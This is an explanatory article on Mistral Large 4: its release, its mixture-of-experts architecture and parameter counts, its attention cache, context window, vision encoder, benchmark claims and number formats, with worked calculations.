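# Mistral Large 4: its architecture, languages and training on Nvidia chips in Europe

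## What Mistral Large 4 is and how it was released

Mistral Large 4 is a large language model that reads text and images and replies in text. The French company Mistral AI opened a public preview of it on 6 October 2026 and released it for anyone to download on 29 October. It has about 1.05 trillion parameters, more than any other model Mistral has built. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, rates it the strongest downloadable model from outside China, but weaker than the leading Chinese ones.

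Mistral is a Paris company. Arthur Mensch is its chief executive, and Guillaume Lample, a co-founder, is its chief scientist. Its science team has grown from three researchers to roughly 300, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Mistral courts businesses and governments that want to run AI on machines they control, which requires models they can download. Its previous flagship, Mistral Large 3, came out on 2 December 2025. That model has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are in use at any one time, according to Mistral (2025). It was trained on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations at once), according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*. Large 4 stores about 56% more parameters than Large 3 but uses only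 about 20% more at a time. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch, which normally means starting from random numbers rather than the parameters of an existing model.

### The basic terms

A language model is a very long calculation that combines numbers from the user's text with the model's own numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts the parameters, which then stay the same for every user and every question. Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through a few of many parallel sub-networks. It therefore has both a total parameter count, which covers everything it stores, and a smaller count of active parameters, which are the ones it uses at any given step.

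Before the model runs, ordinary software cuts text into tokens, which are words and parts of words, and cuts images into small patches. Each token then becomes a list of numbers. The model outputs the estimated probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and normally runs the model again for the following token, so a 500-token reply takes about 500 passes through the model. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, counting both the input and the reply so far.

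Mistral Large 4 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and it alternates between two kinds of layers. In an attention layer, each token's list of numbers takes in information from the tokens before it, more from some than from others. In "the cat left the tower because it was hungry", attention lets the numbers for "it" draw on those for "cat". A feed-forward layer processes each token separately, multiplying its numbers by large tables of parameters. Feed-forward layers hold most of the parameters in a model like Large 4, and they are the layers that a mixture of experts splits up.

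Pre-training is the first stage of training and usually the largest. The model processes an enormous body of text, predicting each next token, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. The usual penalty for one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If *p* was 0.5, the penalty is 0.69, and if *p* was 0.01, it is 4.61, so confident mistakes are penalized far more than mild doubt. Training reduces the average penalty. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet very good at following instructions.

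Developers therefore add further stages, collectively called post-training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a full sequence for a much smaller mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters. After pre-training, the model goes through a "mid-training" stage and is then trained to handle longer texts. Next, it learns to imitate examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of answers in which one is better (direct preference optimisation), and finally undergoes reinforcement learning. Companies differ in which stages they use and in what order.

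Reinforcement learning matters most for Large 4 because it is the difference between the October preview and the model that people can now download. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In the common version that the newsletter SemiAnalysis describes, the model makes a group of attempts, called rollouts, at the same task, and each score is compared with the group's average. Suppose the task is to repair a faulty program, and two of eight attempts pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. Training reinforces the two successes, which are 0.75 above the average, and suppresses the six failures, which are 0.25 below it. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Tasks therefore need to be at a difficulty where the model sometimes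 succeeds and sometimes fails.

When a company releases a model with open weights, anyone can download the parameters and run them on their own hardware, though the licence may still restrict what they do with them. The training data and training software usually stay private. Maier uses this narrower term for Large 4, rather than "open source", because a firm that wants to sell the model as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. Large 3 came under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such condition.

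### From the joke to the download

In June 2026, users of X and Reddit invented an enormous Mistral model called "Le Chaton Fat". They made fake benchmark charts for it, and some gave it more than 30 trillion parameters. Mensch joined in, writing that the name was really "le gros chaton" (the big kitten). The company later nicknamed its real model "Le Chonk", after internet slang for a very fat cat.

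The preview opened on 6 October. Customers could send text and images to the model on Mistral's servers, but they could not download it. The list price was $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens, and Mistral halved both for the first two weeks. In the announcement, Mistral promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Until then, it said, security specialists, vetted partners and state authorities would test the model for dangerous behaviour, using a version with looser moderation and stronger cyber abilities. Franzen, who had spoken to Lample, reported that the weights would come out on 27 October and that Mistral also wanted the time to continue reinforcement learning before it settled on a final version.

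Mistral released the weights on 29 October, two days after the date in Franzen's report and within the period it had announced. It published them on Hugging Face, the website where most developers share models. Hugging Face published a post about the model the same day, *Welcome Le Chonk* (merve, 2026). The downloadable model differed slightly from the one customers had been using. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that it had three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, guided by customer feedback. Early testers had asked for more control over how long the model thinks before it answers, so Mistral added low and medium settings to the existing high one. It also released a compressed version that fits on four of Nvidia's recent GPUs.

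The extra training changed the values of the parameters but, as far as anyone has reported, not their number or arrangement, so a description of the preview's size also applies to the released model. Test results can differ between the two versions. The score on one test of coding in a terminal rose from 28% to 41% in those three weeks, so any test score for "Mistral Large 4" should have a date, or at least the word "preview" where it applies.

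### The basic facts, and how many GPUs

Most of the figures people quote for the model come from the announcement of 6 October and the model page in Mistral's technical documentation. The model page gives the size as 1.05 trillion parameters, which the announcement rounds to 1 trillion.

| Property | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.05 trillion | Mistral, model page |
| Active parameters | 49 billion per token | Mistral, model page |
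| Vision encoder (the part that turns images into tokens) | 1.6 billion parameters | Mistral, model page |
| Context window | 1 million tokens | Mistral, model page |
| Training hardware | 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs | Mistral, announcement |
| Languages in the training data | more than 160 | Mistral, announcement |
| Input | text and images | Stanciuc |
| Output | text, including program code | Stanciuc |

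Other sources give different figures for two of these rows. Stanciuc gives 52 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion, and the higher figure also appears in the name of Unsloth's repackaged copy of the weights, *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*. Maier explains that the higher figure includes the model's input and output layers, which turn tokens into numbers and numbers back into tokens.

The other is the number of GPUs. Mistral's announcement has 3,800, while Franzen has 4,000. Nothing suggests a second count behind the higher number. Franzen was working from material that Mistral had supplied for the same launch, and 3,800 becomes 4,000 as soon as someone rounds it to the nearest thousand. The gap is about 5%, too small to matter for any estimate of what the training took. (3,800 is probably a rounded figure too. Nvidia usually installs these chips in racks of 72, and 53 full racks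 would hold 3,816.)

The plain reading of Mistral's wording, "3,800 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs", is 3,800 individual GPUs, and Franzen's figure is also a number of GPUs. Deutscher (2026), in *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap*, instead counts 3,800 "chips" and explains that each one combines two Blackwell GPUs with a central processor. Nvidia does sell Grace Blackwell in units of that kind, and 3,800 GPUs would make up about 1,900 of them. If Mistral had meant 3,800 such units, it would have trained the model on 7,600 GPUs, and every calculation of computing power, electricity or cost would double.

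### What Mistral has documented

Mistral ended the October announcement by promising to share more about the model's architecture, more benchmark results and its post-training methods before releasing the weights. It has kept the three parts of that promise to rather different degrees.

Mistral published a new set of benchmark results with the weights on 29 October, most of them on coding and security. The architecture became public largely through the weights, because software cannot run a model without knowing how many layers it has, how wide they are and how many experts each one contains. By 9 November Maier could report that each token goes through 4 of 128 experts plus one that all tokens share. The weights do not show why Mistral chose those numbers or what else its engineers tried.

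Post-training is the least documented part of the model's development. Deutscher relays Mistral's description of its software, which runs tens of thousands of rollouts in parallel. According to that description, the rollouts produced 33 billion tokens a day, and a little under half of those tokens were used to adjust the model. The description does not cover which tasks the model practised on, in what proportions, or how the scoring worked. Another laboratory would need all of these details to repeat the result or to judge what the model had learned to aim for.

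Many developers publish such details in a technical report alongside a model, but none seems to have appeared for Large 4 by early December 2026. Mistral did publish one in 2025 for a much less prominent model, its first trained to reason at length. That paper, *Magistral*, describes the company's reinforcement learning system and a simple method for controlling which language the model reasons in. It also reports that reinforcement learning on text alone maintained or improved the model's handling of images.

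Franzen reports that training took roughly two months, but Deutscher, writing on the same day, noted that Mistral had not specified the duration. The figure therefore rests on a press report. Mistral also does not appear to have published the number of tokens in the pre-training data or the total computation, so outsiders have to estimate both from the number of chips, their speed and the reported two months. For Large 3, Mistral keeps a page on its legal website with release dates and a downloadable documentation file. An equivalent file for Large 4 could provide some of the details missing from the announcements.

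## Mixture of experts: 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion active

An ordinary transformer uses all the parameters in every layer to process each token, so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the computation per token. In a mixture of experts, each token uses only a few of the sub-networks, or experts, in a feed-forward layer, so the model can have more parameters without a proportional increase in computation. Large 4 uses about 5% of its parameters for each token.

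### One token through one layer

Take the list of numbers that represents a token as it leaves an attention layer, and call it *x*. In Large 3 the list is 7,168 numbers long, according to ApX, a site that catalogues model specifications. A small layer called the router stores another list of the same length for each expert. It multiplies that list with *x*, number by number, and adds up the products. The result is the expert's score for this token:

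*s*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ · *x*

The software keeps the few experts with the highest scores (four, in Large 4) and skips all the others. It then turns the scores it has kept into weights that add up to 1:

*g*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ), where *j* runs over the kept experts

Suppose the four best scores are 3, 2, 2 and 1. The weights are then 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. Each of the four experts transforms *x* in its own way, the software multiplies each output by its weight, and it adds the results together. One further expert, the shared expert, processes every token whatever the router's scores, and its output goes into the sum as well. The layer finally adds back the list it started from:

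*y* = *x* + *F*ₛ(*x*) + Σᵢ *g*ᵢ *F*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *F*ₛ is the shared expert, *F*ᵢ is expert number *i*, and the sum again covers only the kept experts. Models differ in details such as how they turn scores into weights. An NVIDIA training library includes a default configuration for a "Mistral4" design with the dimensions of the much smaller Mistral Small 4. In that configuration the kept weights add up to 1, and they may well do so in Large 4 too.

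Each mixture-of-experts layer has its own router and experts, so expert 17 in one layer is unrelated to expert 17 in the next. Choosing four experts out of 128 allows about 10.7 million combinations in each layer.

Despite their name, the experts are mostly not specialists in subjects such as law or chemistry. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) looked for such specialists in an earlier Mistral model and found that the choice of experts depended more on the form of the text than on its subject. Indentation in program code, for instance, tended to go to the same experts, while biology papers went to much the same experts as philosophy papers.

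The figure of 4 experts out of 128 comes from Maier. At launch, Mistral called the design "granular" (made of many small experts) but didn't give a number. Maier's figure is credible because Mistral has used this layout before. ApX lists 128 experts, 4 active and 1 shared, for Large 3, and vLLM's guide to running Mistral Small 4, *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, lists the same numbers.

### What the 49 and 52 billion count

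Mistral itself has given both 49 billion and 52 billion as the number of active parameters. Its model page had the lower figure on 6 October and, according to CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026), the higher one at the end of the month. The model card on Hugging Face confirms that the embedding (input) and output layers account for the difference. The count for Small 4 varies in the same way. *Mistral Small 4*, a page of notes on that model, lists 6 billion active parameters, or 8 billion with those layers.

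The embedding layer is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the software looks up the row for each incoming token. The output layer has a table of the same shape. Large 3 has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and 7,168 numbers in each row, so each table holds 0.94 billion numbers and the two together hold 1.9 billion.

For Large 4 the gap is about 3 billion, or between 2 and 4 billion allowing for rounding, so either the vocabulary has grown or each token's list of numbers has become longer. If the vocabulary is unchanged, each list has between about 7,600 and 15,300 numbers.

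For estimating computation, the best figure lies between the two. Looking up a row costs almost nothing, while the output layer has to multiply its whole table for each token the model writes. Half of the 3 billion therefore belongs in the count, which gives roughly 50.5 billion. At about two operations per parameter, one token costs 0.1 trillion FLOP, against 2.1 trillion if the model used everything it stores. (Attention adds more as the text gets longer.)

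All the experts have to be loaded in memory, because the next token may need any of them. The active parameter counts therefore don't show how much memory the model needs, and CodeReport Global warns against confusing the two. Unsloth's 8-bit copy of Large 4 takes up about 1.1 terabytes, while 52 billion parameters at one byte each would take up 52 gigabytes. Fetching experts only when a token needs them does not help a busy server much, because with evenly spread routing, a batch of 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts in a layer.

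Two models with 49 billion active parameters can differ in quality because their total parameters, the amount of text used in pretraining and their later training can vary greatly.

### How large one expert is

The published totals are enough to estimate the size of an expert. Let *E* be the number of parameters in one expert, added up over all the layers. Let *D* be everything that every token uses: the attention layers, the shared expert, the embedding and output tables, and any ordinary feed-forward layers. In billions,

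*D* + 128*E* = 1,050

*D* + 4*E* = 52

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 124*E* = 998, so *E* is about 8.0 billion and *D* about 19.8 billion. The 128 experts hold about 1,030 billion parameters in total, or 98% of the model. Each token uses about 32 billion parameters from its four chosen experts and 20 billion from the parts that all tokens share.

The calculation assumes that all 128 experts are the same size, that each layer with experts uses four of them, and that both totals cover the same parts of the model. The total of 1,050 billion may include the 1.6-billion-parameter vision encoder, but leaving it out changes *E* by only about 0.01 billion. Rounding could move *D* by about half a billion in either direction.

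However, the totals cannot confirm Maier's expert count, because a model that used 8 of 256 experts, each half the size, would have the same totals and the same *D*.

Large 3 can be used to test the method because more of its dimensions are public. Its usual figures of 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters include a vision encoder. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists the two parts separately, with 673 billion parameters in the language model, 39 billion of them active, and 2.5 billion in the encoder. With the language model's figures, the same two equations give an *E* of 5.1 billion and a *D* of 18.5 billion.

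According to ApX's specifications, each expert in Large 3 has three tables of 7,168 by 4,096 numbers per layer, or 88.1 million parameters. Dividing the total of 5.11 billion parameters per expert by 88.1 million gives 58.0, so 58 of the model's 61 layers should contain experts. The other three would be ordinary layers, which is consistent with ApX also listing a size for ordinary feed-forward layers. For Small 4, the equations predict 0.907 billion parameters per expert, close to the 0.906 billion calculated from NVIDIA's default configuration.

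| Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Routed experts used | *E* (billions) | *D* (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 | 13 | 2 of 8 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 28% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 | 6.5 | 4 of 128 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.5% |
| Mistral Large 3, language model only | 673 | 39 | 4 of 128 | 5.1 | 18.5 | 5.8% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 | 52 | 4 of 128 | 8.0 | 19.8 | 5.0% |

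Large 4 has 377 billion more parameters than Large 3's language model, and the routed experts account for about 376 billion of them. The part that every token uses has hardly grown. Some of its apparent growth may come from how the parameters were counted, because the figure of 39 billion active parameters for Large 3 seems to leave out one of the two vocabulary tables.

Summed across all layers, each expert is about 57% larger than in Large 3. Mistral may have enlarged the experts within each layer, added layers, or both, but the totals do not show which. The language model's active parameter count rose by between a quarter and a third. The headline figures of 41 and 49 billion give a smaller rise, about 20%, because the 41 billion includes Large 3's vision encoder.

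### Keeping the experts busy

Combining several networks through a learned selector goes back to 1991, but its use in large language models starts with Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017). *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* describes models with up to 137 billion parameters, when one billion was large for a language model. These were recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word after another, with a layer of experts between the recurrent layers. The paper already describes the main parts of today's method, including a router that keeps only the few best-scoring experts.

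It also describes what goes wrong if the router learns without constraints. Early in training, some experts are slightly better than others by chance. The router sends them more tokens, so they improve faster and receive even more. Eventually a handful of experts process nearly all the tokens. The remaining parameters still take up memory but contribute almost nothing, so a model with 128 experts may in effect have ten.

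Uneven routing also wastes hardware. Large models spread their experts over many GPUs, and the other GPUs sit idle while the one with a popular expert finishes its work. Some early systems capped the number of tokens an expert could accept in one batch. Tokens over the cap skipped the experts in that layer, which kept the GPUs in sync but made predictions worse.

Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to the scores, so that less popular experts got a chance, and penalized uneven use. A simpler penalty became standard after Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) used it in *Switch Transformers*, where each token goes to a single expert:

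penalty = α · *N* · Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ

*N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the average probability the router gave it. With 128 equally used experts, every *f* and *P* is 1/128 and the expression after α equals 1. If one expert receives every token with probability 1, the expression equals 128. Training adds this penalty to the usual one for poor predictions, and α sets its weight (0.01 in that paper).

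The two aims conflict. A strong penalty may send a token away from a busy expert that suits it best, but if the penalty is weak, the imbalance returns.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek avoided most of this conflict. Each expert has an adjustable number, its bias, which the software adds to the expert's score when it picks the top few. After every training step, the software lowers the bias slightly if the expert had too many tokens and raises it slightly if it had too few. Each change was 0.001 for most of the training, so 100 steps of overload in a row would lower an expert's bias by 0.1, on scores that run from 0 to 1.

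This works because the bias affects only the choice of experts. The software calculates the chosen experts' weights from the original scores, so the balancing does not distort how much each one contributes. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. Mistral does not appear to have described how it balanced the experts in Large 4.

### From eight large experts to many small ones

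Mistral was early to release a strong open model of this type. Mixtral 8x7B, from December 2023, has 8 experts in each layer and uses 2 of them for each token. It has about 47 billion parameters in total, rather than the 56 billion its name suggests, because only the feed-forward layers exist in eight copies. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, it needs about as much computation as a 14-billion-parameter model, though a computer has to hold all eight experts in memory.

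Mixtral's experts were full-sized feed-forward networks. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposed splitting such networks into smaller ones, known as "granular" or "fine-grained" experts. For example, a layer that uses 2 of its 16 experts for each token can split each expert into 4 and use 8 of the resulting 64. The parameter count and the computation per token stay the same, but the number of possible combinations rises from 120 to more than 4.4 billion, so the router can choose a combination that matches each token much more closely.

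The same paper introduced shared experts to this design. Almost any token needs some common processing, such as basic grammar. Without a shared expert, many of the routed experts would each have to learn and store this separately. The paper's 16-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA 2 7B, which is not a mixture of experts, with around 40% of the computation.

DeepSeek-V3 applied both ideas on a large scale in December 2024, with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. Large 3 is close to it in almost every published dimension. Both have 61 layers, represent each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, and use ordinary feed-forward networks in just three layers. They differ in their experts, though, with DeepSeek-V3 having 256 per layer and using 8 for each token, while Large 3 has 128, each twice as large, and uses 4.

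Mistral's models are more granular than Mixtral, but less granular than the design they resemble most. Small 4, Large 3 and apparently Large 4 each have 128 experts, although Large 4 is almost nine times the size of Small 4. Mistral may have had practical reasons for choosing less granularity. Using four experts per token instead of eight means the system sends each token to fewer places, and GPUs handle a few large multiplications more efficiently than many small ones. The drawback is a coarser choice of experts for each token.

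### How sparse a model should be

A sparser model uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token. Large 4 uses 4.7% or 5.0%, depending on the count, which makes it a little sparser than Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 but not unusual. Developers of open models often put the total and active parameter counts in the name, as in "1T-A52B". Unsloth's catalogue has variants labelled 2.4T-A95B, 397B-A17B and 122B-A10B, with active shares of 4.0%, 4.3% and 8.2%. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is sparser than any of these. It has nearly as many parameters as Large 4, at 1.04 trillion, but uses about 32 billion, or 3.1%.

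Moonshot published the experiments behind that choice in *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025). The team trained a series of small models that all used eight experts per token but had different total numbers of experts, and measured how much computation each needed to reach the same quality of prediction. Models with 48 times as many experts as they used per token needed the least. Models with a ratio of 8 needed 1.69 times as much computation, those with a ratio of 16 needed 1.39 times as much, and those with a ratio of 32 needed 1.15 times as much.

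Large 4's ratio is 32. If Moonshot's results carried over, a ratio of 48 would have let Mistral reach equally good predictions with about 13% less computation, but Mistral would have had to store and serve either a larger model or one with smaller experts. Each further increase in the ratio saves less computation, while memory use and traffic between chips keep growing. Moonshot said it stopped at 48 because a sparser model would be more demanding to run.

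Other studies from 2025 found similar trends. Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple, in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), found that for a fixed training budget, the best share of inactive parameters rises with the size of the model, towards 100% for the very largest. Tian and colleagues, in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary ones grew as the active share fell and as the training budget rose. They then tested their formula for this advantage on a model with 0.85 billion active parameters. It matched an ordinary model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens of text, with about a seventh of the computation.

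Those results mostly concern how well a model predicts text, and some evidence suggests that reasoning behaves differently. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained families of models on a fixed compute budget. Adding experts kept improving the models' recall of facts, but performance on mathematical problems levelled off and then declined, even as text prediction continued to improve. Of two models that predicted text equally well, the one with more active parameters reasoned better. Neither subsequent reinforcement learning nor extra computation when answering removed this pattern.

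Apple's team found something similar in reading comprehension, where denser models did better than sparser ones with the same prediction quality. Large 4 and Kimi K2 have almost the same total number of parameters, but Large 4 has 49 billion active and Kimi K2 has 32 billion. If the finding holds at this scale, Large 4 could have an advantage on long chains of reasoning. That is very uncertain, because the models in these experiments were far smaller. A comparison of the two finished models would also reflect a year of progress in data and post-training.

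In the 2017 paper, models with 65,536 experts had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) 39% below that of an ordinary model with the same computation. Results were worse with 131,072 experts, and Shazeer and colleagues suspected too much sparsity. Later methods have moved the point at which adding experts worsens results, but a very sparse model still needs enough text to train all its experts. If tokens are routed evenly, each of Large 4's routed experts processes one token in 32, so a training set of 10 trillion tokens would give each expert in a layer about 310 billion.

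## Attention, long context, images and the memory needed to run the model

The attention layers are among the roughly 20 billion parameters that every token uses, so they make up a small part of Large 4. They matter more when the model is running, because attention also needs memory for the text itself. That memory grows with every token, while the parameters take up the same space however long the text is.

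### How attention works

An attention layer multiplies each token's list of numbers by three tables of parameters. The results are three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. The layer then compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far (including its own) and uses the results to mix the values:

*a*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q* · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

output = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

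Here *q* is the current token's query, *k*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ are the key and value of token *j*, and *d* is the length of each list. In the earlier example, "the cat left the tower because it was hungry", if the comparison gives "it" scores of 2 for "cat", 1 for "tower" and 0 for "because", and we ignore the other words, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two thirds of the output for "it" then comes from "cat". Each layer does this in many parallel "heads", each with its own tables.

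Each attention head compares about *n*²/2 pairs of tokens in a text of *n* tokens, which is 500,000 pairs for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. A text 1,000 times as long therefore needs a million times as many comparisons, but only 1,000 times as much work in the feed-forward layers.

Each token uses information only from itself and the tokens before it, so its keys and values stay the same as the text continues. The software computes them once and stores them in GPU memory, in a structure called the key-value cache. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

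### The size of the cache

With ordinary attention, each token adds this much to the cache:

bytes per token = 2 × *L* × *H* × *d* × *b*

The 2 stands for one key and one value, *L* is the number of layers, *H* is the number of heads that store their own keys and values, *d* is the length of each list, and *b* is the number of bytes per number.

Mistral's model page for Large 4 does not give the layer count, the width or the attention design. Those figures are in the configuration file released with the weights. The model card for Large 3 leaves out the number of heads too, so the example here is an older and much smaller model, Mistral Small 3.2. According to the model card *Mistral-Small-3.2-24B-Instruct-2506 β NVFP4A16 Quantization*, it has 40 layers and 8 key-value heads, with 128 numbers per list. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes up

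2 × 40 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 163,840 bytes

A million tokens would need 164 GB, more than three times as much as the model's 24 billion parameters at the same precision. (This is only an illustration of the formula, since Small 3.2 cannot accept a text that long.)

Small 3.2 already reduces the size of its cache through grouped-query attention, in which each group of four query heads shares one set of keys and values. If each of its 32 query heads had separate keys and values, the cache for a million tokens would take up 655 GB.

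The cache avoids recomputing the keys and values, but the model still has to compare each new token with all the earlier ones. In Small 3.2, this takes about 655,000 FLOP per earlier token, while computation with the parameters takes about 48 billion FLOP for each new token, whatever the length of the text. The two are equal at around 73,000 tokens, and at a million, attention would take almost 14 times as much computation as the parameters.

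DeepSeek-V3, which Large 3 closely resembles, uses another method to save memory, called multi-head latent attention. For each token, it stores one compressed list of numbers per layer, from which the model can work out the keys and values for all its heads. Each list has 512 numbers, plus 64 that record the token's position, so with 61 layers and 2 bytes per number, a token takes up 70,272 bytes. A million tokens would need about 70 GB, compared with about 4,000 GB if the model stored ordinary keys and values for its 128 heads. Large 3 also has 61 layers, so its cache is the same size if its compressed lists are the same length.

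Mistral has used latent attention in at least one recent model, Small 4, which it tells users to run with software for this type of attention. According to CodeReport Global, the settings in Hugging Face's example for running Large 4 on eight GPUs include "decode-context parallelism", which gives each GPU the cache for a different part of the text. This is useful when a model has fewer key-value heads than there are GPUs, because several GPUs would otherwise hold copies of the same cache. The setting hints that Large 4 may also use latent attention, but grouped-query attention with very few key-value heads would explain it too. It is also not enough to calculate the size of the cache, which depends on the number of layers and the length of the lists.

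### What a million-token window means

A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or several long novels. Large 3 had a window of 256,000 tokens, according to Mistral, so Large 4 accepts about four times as much text.

The window limits what the model accepts, and developers can extend it without training the model mainly on texts of that length. *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, describes how this worked for another Mistral model. Medium 3.5 has a window of 262,144 tokens, 64 times its base length of 4,096. The method, called YaRN, adjusts how a model keeps track of word order. Many models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. YaRN slows some of these rotations so that distant positions produce angles similar to those from the original training. Developers usually then train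 the model on some longer texts. The guide does not cover how Mistral extended the window of Large 4.

A model may accept a long text and still use it badly. In the simplest test of this, the model must find one sentence hidden in a mass of irrelevant text. Harder tests require it to connect facts from several places or to count something across the whole text. Nvidia researchers ran such tests in 2024 with a benchmark called RULER. All the models they tested had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only half still did well at that length. Newer models are much better, so these results are little guide to Large 4, but they show why advertised windows need to be tested.

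Mistral's model page gives the million-token figure without a test result, and Maier, who reviewed the model's scores in November, mentions the context window but no test of it. Coding tests provide only indirect evidence. Mistral's chart of coding-agent results shows millions of tokens per task, but an agent calls the model many times in one task, so the total does not show how much text the model handled at once.

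People who run the model themselves may not get the full context window. The Hugging Face example limits each text to 131,072 tokens, about an eighth of the maximum, and the server to 16 texts at a time. Operators can raise the token limit, but longer texts leave memory for fewer users.

### How an image becomes tokens

The vision encoder is a separate network with 1.6 billion parameters, about 0.15% of Large 4. It is about a third smaller than the one in Large 3, while the language model grew by more than half. Mistral does not appear to have explained why.

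The model page doesn't give Large 4's patch size either, but the guide to Medium 3.5 describes a similar encoder. That model accepts images of up to 1,540 by 1,540 pixels and cuts them into square patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The largest image has 110 patches along each side, or 12,100 in all. Each patch has 196 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 numbers.

The encoder first multiplies each square's 588 numbers by a table of parameters to get a longer list. It then passes the lists through its own attention and feed-forward layers. Unlike in the language model, every square can take in information from every other, including those further down the image. A small network, the projector, then converts the results to the width that the language model uses. The language model treats them like the lists for words, so it can use the relevant part of a photograph when answering a question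 about it.

Some Mistral models, including Small 3.2, merge each block of four squares into one token before this last step, so an image of the maximum size becomes 3,025 tokens instead of 12,100. In Small 3.2, those tokens take up about 0.5 GB of cache, as much as about 2,300 English words. The encoder needs to run only once per image, however long the reply is.

Mistral advised users of Large 3 to keep images close to square and to crop very wide or thin ones. It also warned that the model could be weaker than models designed mainly for vision.

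Mistral calls Large 4 "natively multimodal". Developers normally use the phrase for models that learn from images and text together during the main training, rather than text models that get an image encoder afterwards. But there is no agreed threshold, so a company could use it for a model trained on images from the start of pre-training or only in the last part. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know when images entered the training data and how many there were, and the announcement gives neither. Here the phrase applies only to the model's input, since the output is always text.

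### The visual-grounding result

Mistral says Large 4 outperforms the leading closed models at visual grounding, the task of finding the part of an image that a description refers to. A model might have to give the coordinates of "the second valve from the left" in a photograph of a factory. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen need this skill to click the right button.

The evidence is a test called Dense 200. Maier reports that Large 4 scored 42% on it and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 41%. Maier thinks a one-point margin "says little either way", and a rough calculation supports this. If the test has 200 images, as its name may suggest, and each is marked pass or fail, one point is two images. The 95% margin of error on the difference would then be almost 10 points if each model had taken a separate random set of 200 images.

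Both models were presumably tested on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise because an unusually hard image lowers both scores. If they had the same outcome on 80% of the images, the margin of error would still be about 6 points. If each model were tested on a different set of images, each set would need about 19,000 images to distinguish a one-point lead from chance. Rounding adds uncertainty, since scores reported as 42% and 41% could be almost identical or nearly two points apart.

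The result is better evidence that the two models are about equally good at this task than that Large 4 is ahead. Matching the other model would still be impressive for one anyone can download, especially after the weaknesses Mistral listed for Large 3. But the score comes from Mistral's own announcement and is for the October preview, and both models got well under half of the test right.

### Number formats

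The memory needed for the parameters depends on how many bits the software uses for each one. Models often use a 16-bit format called BF16, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the rough size of the number) and seven for the digits. Large 4's 1.05 trillion parameters would take up 2.1 TB in this format and 1.05 TB at 8 bits. The usual 8-bit format for parameters has four exponent bits and three for the digits, so the numbers it can represent between 1 and 2 are 0.125 apart.

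Four bits can form 16 patterns, which Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and the negatives of these numbers. Parameters vary far too much in size for these values alone to represent them well, so NVFP4 divides the parameters into groups of 16 and stores an 8-bit scaling factor for each group, plus one more factor for the whole table.

Suppose the largest parameter in a group is 0.24. Dividing it by a scaling factor of 0.04 gives 6, the top of the range. A parameter of 0.11 becomes 2.75, which the software rounds to 3, and multiplying by 0.04 later gives 0.12. A parameter of 0.004 becomes 0.1 and rounds to zero. One unusually large parameter makes the rounding coarser for the whole group, which is why the groups are small.

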